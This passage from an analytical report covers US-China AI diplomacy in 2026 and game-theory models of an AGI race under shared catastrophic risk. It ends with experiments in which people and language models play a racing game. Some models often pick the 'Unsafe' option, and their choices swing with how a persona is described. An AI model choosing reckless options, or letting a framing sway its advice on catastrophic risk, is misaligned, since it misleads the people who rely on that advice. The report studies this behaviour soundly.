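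Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

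At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, according to the Chinese state news agency's account of both leaders' remarks, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi described a danger shared by both countries, close to the critics' concern about loss of control, but in that account he did not say that the winner of a race would lose too, or offer to slow down.

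The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He added that competition would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention the agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account used the phrase "minimum guardrails". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global regulation of AI.

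Bessent still described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the summit. He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, the United States has some time to spend on safety.

An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, and shared testing methods could make both countries' systems safer. But these measures give Washington and Beijing little reason to expect each other to hold back, because neither government has promised to. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

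## When a ruinous win deters a competitor: models and experiments

Washington and Beijing each still have to plan for a rival that may race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026), David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that when everyone shares a disaster, making it worse deters nobody.

### Why a shared disaster can fail to deter

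Tan models two countries, either of which can deploy AGI at any moment. The leader deploys first and pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* its AGI is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share *S*. If the AGI is unsafe, each country suffers a disaster that costs it *D*. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

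The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels when a country compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever the prize is above

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

Suppose the follower gets nothing, the investment is 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Each country will then deploy once the prize reaches 12.5, whatever the disaster would cost. To break even, the leader needs a prize of 37.5 if *D* is 100, and 262.5 if *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. The gap, measured as the break-even threshold minus the deployment threshold, grows from 25 to 250 as the disaster gets worse. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts in the opposite order, so its sign is wrong.)

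With a prize of 20 and *D* at 100, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. With *D* at 1,000, they expect −194 and −200. In both cases, victory is worse than peace but 6 better than defeat.

This result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0, and a country would deploy only if the prize exceeded the break-even level, which rises with *D*. Tan draws this contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. He says his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is taken as given. That may fairly describe the last days of a close race, but it is less convincing for the years before, when one government's restraint could still influence the other.

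The disaster stops cancelling if a country thinks it is safer than its rival, but then it becomes a further reason to race. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. By going first, it believes, it lowers the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. Tan calls the value of that reduction the "saviour premium":

*D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

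With *D* at 100 the premium is 10, which covers the whole investment, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Its eagerness to go first grows with its fear of disaster. Two rivals can both reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one. Tan sees the same logic in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified building powerful AI.

A worse disaster is a stronger deterrent to a country that thinks its rival is safer, though few governments think so well of their rivals. A country that rated its rival 80% safe and itself 70% would race only for a prize above about 29 if *D* were 100, and above about 157 if *D* were 1,000.

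One of Tan's two proposals for changing the incentives is a penalty that the leader pays if its AGI is unsafe. Because only the leader pays it, the penalty does not cancel out. With *D* at 100, a penalty of 100 would raise the deployment threshold to the break-even prize of 37.5. Tan recommends doubling the penalty so that the leader also accounts for the follower's losses. He concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover the ruin of the world, so the penalty would work best against accidents that people survive.

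The other way is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed 40% of it, the deployment threshold would rise to 62.5, the same as under Tan's recommended penalty. With an equal split, no prize would be large enough to make leading better than following.

Tan also expects that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But his model leaves out the possibility that an accident would convince each government that the other had become more cautious.

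### When restraint changes the outcome

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about restraint, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of experts. A pausing state takes every precaution and runs no such risk, but is less likely to win. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's level of safety matters.

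A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states *C*. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If a state has a probability *p* of winning, its own safety is *s* and its rival's is *r*, its expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Roussel and colleagues present their results mainly as charts, so the numbers below are calculated from their formula for two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 (so a safe loss is worth 0) and technological uncertainty of 0.1. At that level of uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

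If its rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% but creates a 12.3% chance of disaster. Once *C* reaches 1.59, the risk outweighs the gain, so a mutual pause is stable.

Pausing achieves much less if the rival races. The rival will probably win anyway, so the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to 12.3%, while the pausing state's own chance of a safe win drops from 42.5% to 18.2%. Pausing is then worthwhile only if *C* is at least 8.87.

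A racing winner's expected payoff turns negative when *C* is above 5.67. Between 5.67 and 8.87, then, victory is Pyrrhic but a state should still race against a racing rival. At *C* = 7, one state's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the mirror image:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.676 |
| Race | −0.164 | −0.625 |

This is a trust dilemma, and the states need very little trust to solve it. A state does better to pause unless it thinks its rival is more than 93% likely to race. At *C* = 2, that threshold is only 21%. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal in this model, as long as each state thinks the other might pause.

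This result differs from Tan's because a "pausing" state in this model keeps developing superintelligence and still beats an equally capable racing rival 18% of the time. Pausing makes a disaster less likely only because of those wins. If a pausing state could never win, the disaster term would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model, and racing against a racing rival would be better than pausing by 0.425 however large *C* was.

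For the same reason, a mutual pause here is not a moratorium in the ordinary sense. Each state gets 0.5 because one of them goes on to build superintelligence safely. Suppose instead that a pause meant nobody built it, and that this was worth 0 to both. A lone racer would then be certain to win, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and the pause would be stable only if *C* were above 5.67. In that version, the prospect of a Pyrrhic victory is exactly what keeps the peace. (Valuing peace at 0 is harsh, since it makes peace no better than a safe defeat. A higher value would make the pause easier to keep.)

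Other assumptions also move the thresholds. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches about 0.8, and pausing against a racing rival is the better choice once *C* reaches about 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has a larger effect on the second threshold, lowering it to about 2.2, because speed then has less influence on who wins.

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause than the laggard. A leader with a 0.2 advantage in capability would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. It should pause once *C* reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard races, because it would still win 62% of the time. But the laggard will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead, since the leader can be careful and still probably win, but the leader's caution can also tempt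 a weaker rival to race despite the risk.

How governments see *C* matters more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes governments then set up. Most of this evidence predates 2025, when winning the race became official American policy. Polls also measure voters' fears, which may not decide a government's policy.

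Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model is also limited by having only one round. A real government could pause at first and change its mind if it saw its rival race. That would make pausing less risky, provided the government found out in time to catch up.

### A model that contains both results

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will build AGI. The first mover gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates.

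Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below 0.5. A country that accelerates while the other keeps to the baseline therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is stable, if the loss is larger.

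If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 2.4. A shared harm of 3 is enough to deter a country whose rival holds back. But if the rival has already accelerated, both countries will suffer the harm whatever the second one does, so it doesn't affect the second country's choice. Accelerating is still better by 2.4, even if the harm is 1,000.

Tan's model is therefore consistent with that of Abraham and colleagues. A shared disaster can deter a country from starting a race, but in both models it gives a country no reason to drop out if its rival will continue.

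The RAND model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer did add to it, as in Katja Grace's comparison with people sprinting over thin ice, dropping out would reduce the danger and so make more sense. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

In a longer version of the game, the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, and restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away. Suppose the shared cost is only 1, too low to prevent a prisoner's dilemma in the single-round game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint becomes stable as long as careful development earns about 0.16 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 1.4 more per round.

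In this longer game, countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. It also stops deterring cheating at the end of the game, because if a country gets AGI immediately by cheating, there are no later rounds in which to punish it. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

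### How people and language models played

In all these models, players calculate their payoffs correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

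The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, so the experiment tested a private harm, which should deter players more effectively than a shared one because they can escape it by losing.

Among the 338 people in the main analysis, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% reduced Unsafe choices from 64.0% to 55.8%. Raising it again to 90% made no significant difference (56.4%), although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Their measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict Unsafe choices.

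The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. This fits a trust dilemma, but Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and warn that it does not prove cause and effect.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. Players who were ahead after two Safe choices were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

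The payoffs also make it hard to tell whether people were chasing a ruinous win. If a race lasts the expected nine rounds and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties for first place. With a maximum risk of 90%, that player can expect only 6.8 points, while one who chooses Safe just once loses by half a step and keeps 16.6 points for certain. Tying is therefore worse than losing at 90%, but better at 60%, where the tie is worth 27.2 points. But even a player who wants to lose earns more by choosing Unsafe in the other eight rounds, so a high share of Unsafe choices does not show that people ignored the danger.

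In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (including Fernández Domingos and Han) repeated the experiment with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The models also reacted to risk in different ways. The table shows, to the nearest whole percentage, the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for people (from the second round onwards) and for the five models with published figures at all three levels:

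| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

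It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government asked a language model whether to race, the answer might therefore depend more on how the government described itself than on the danger.
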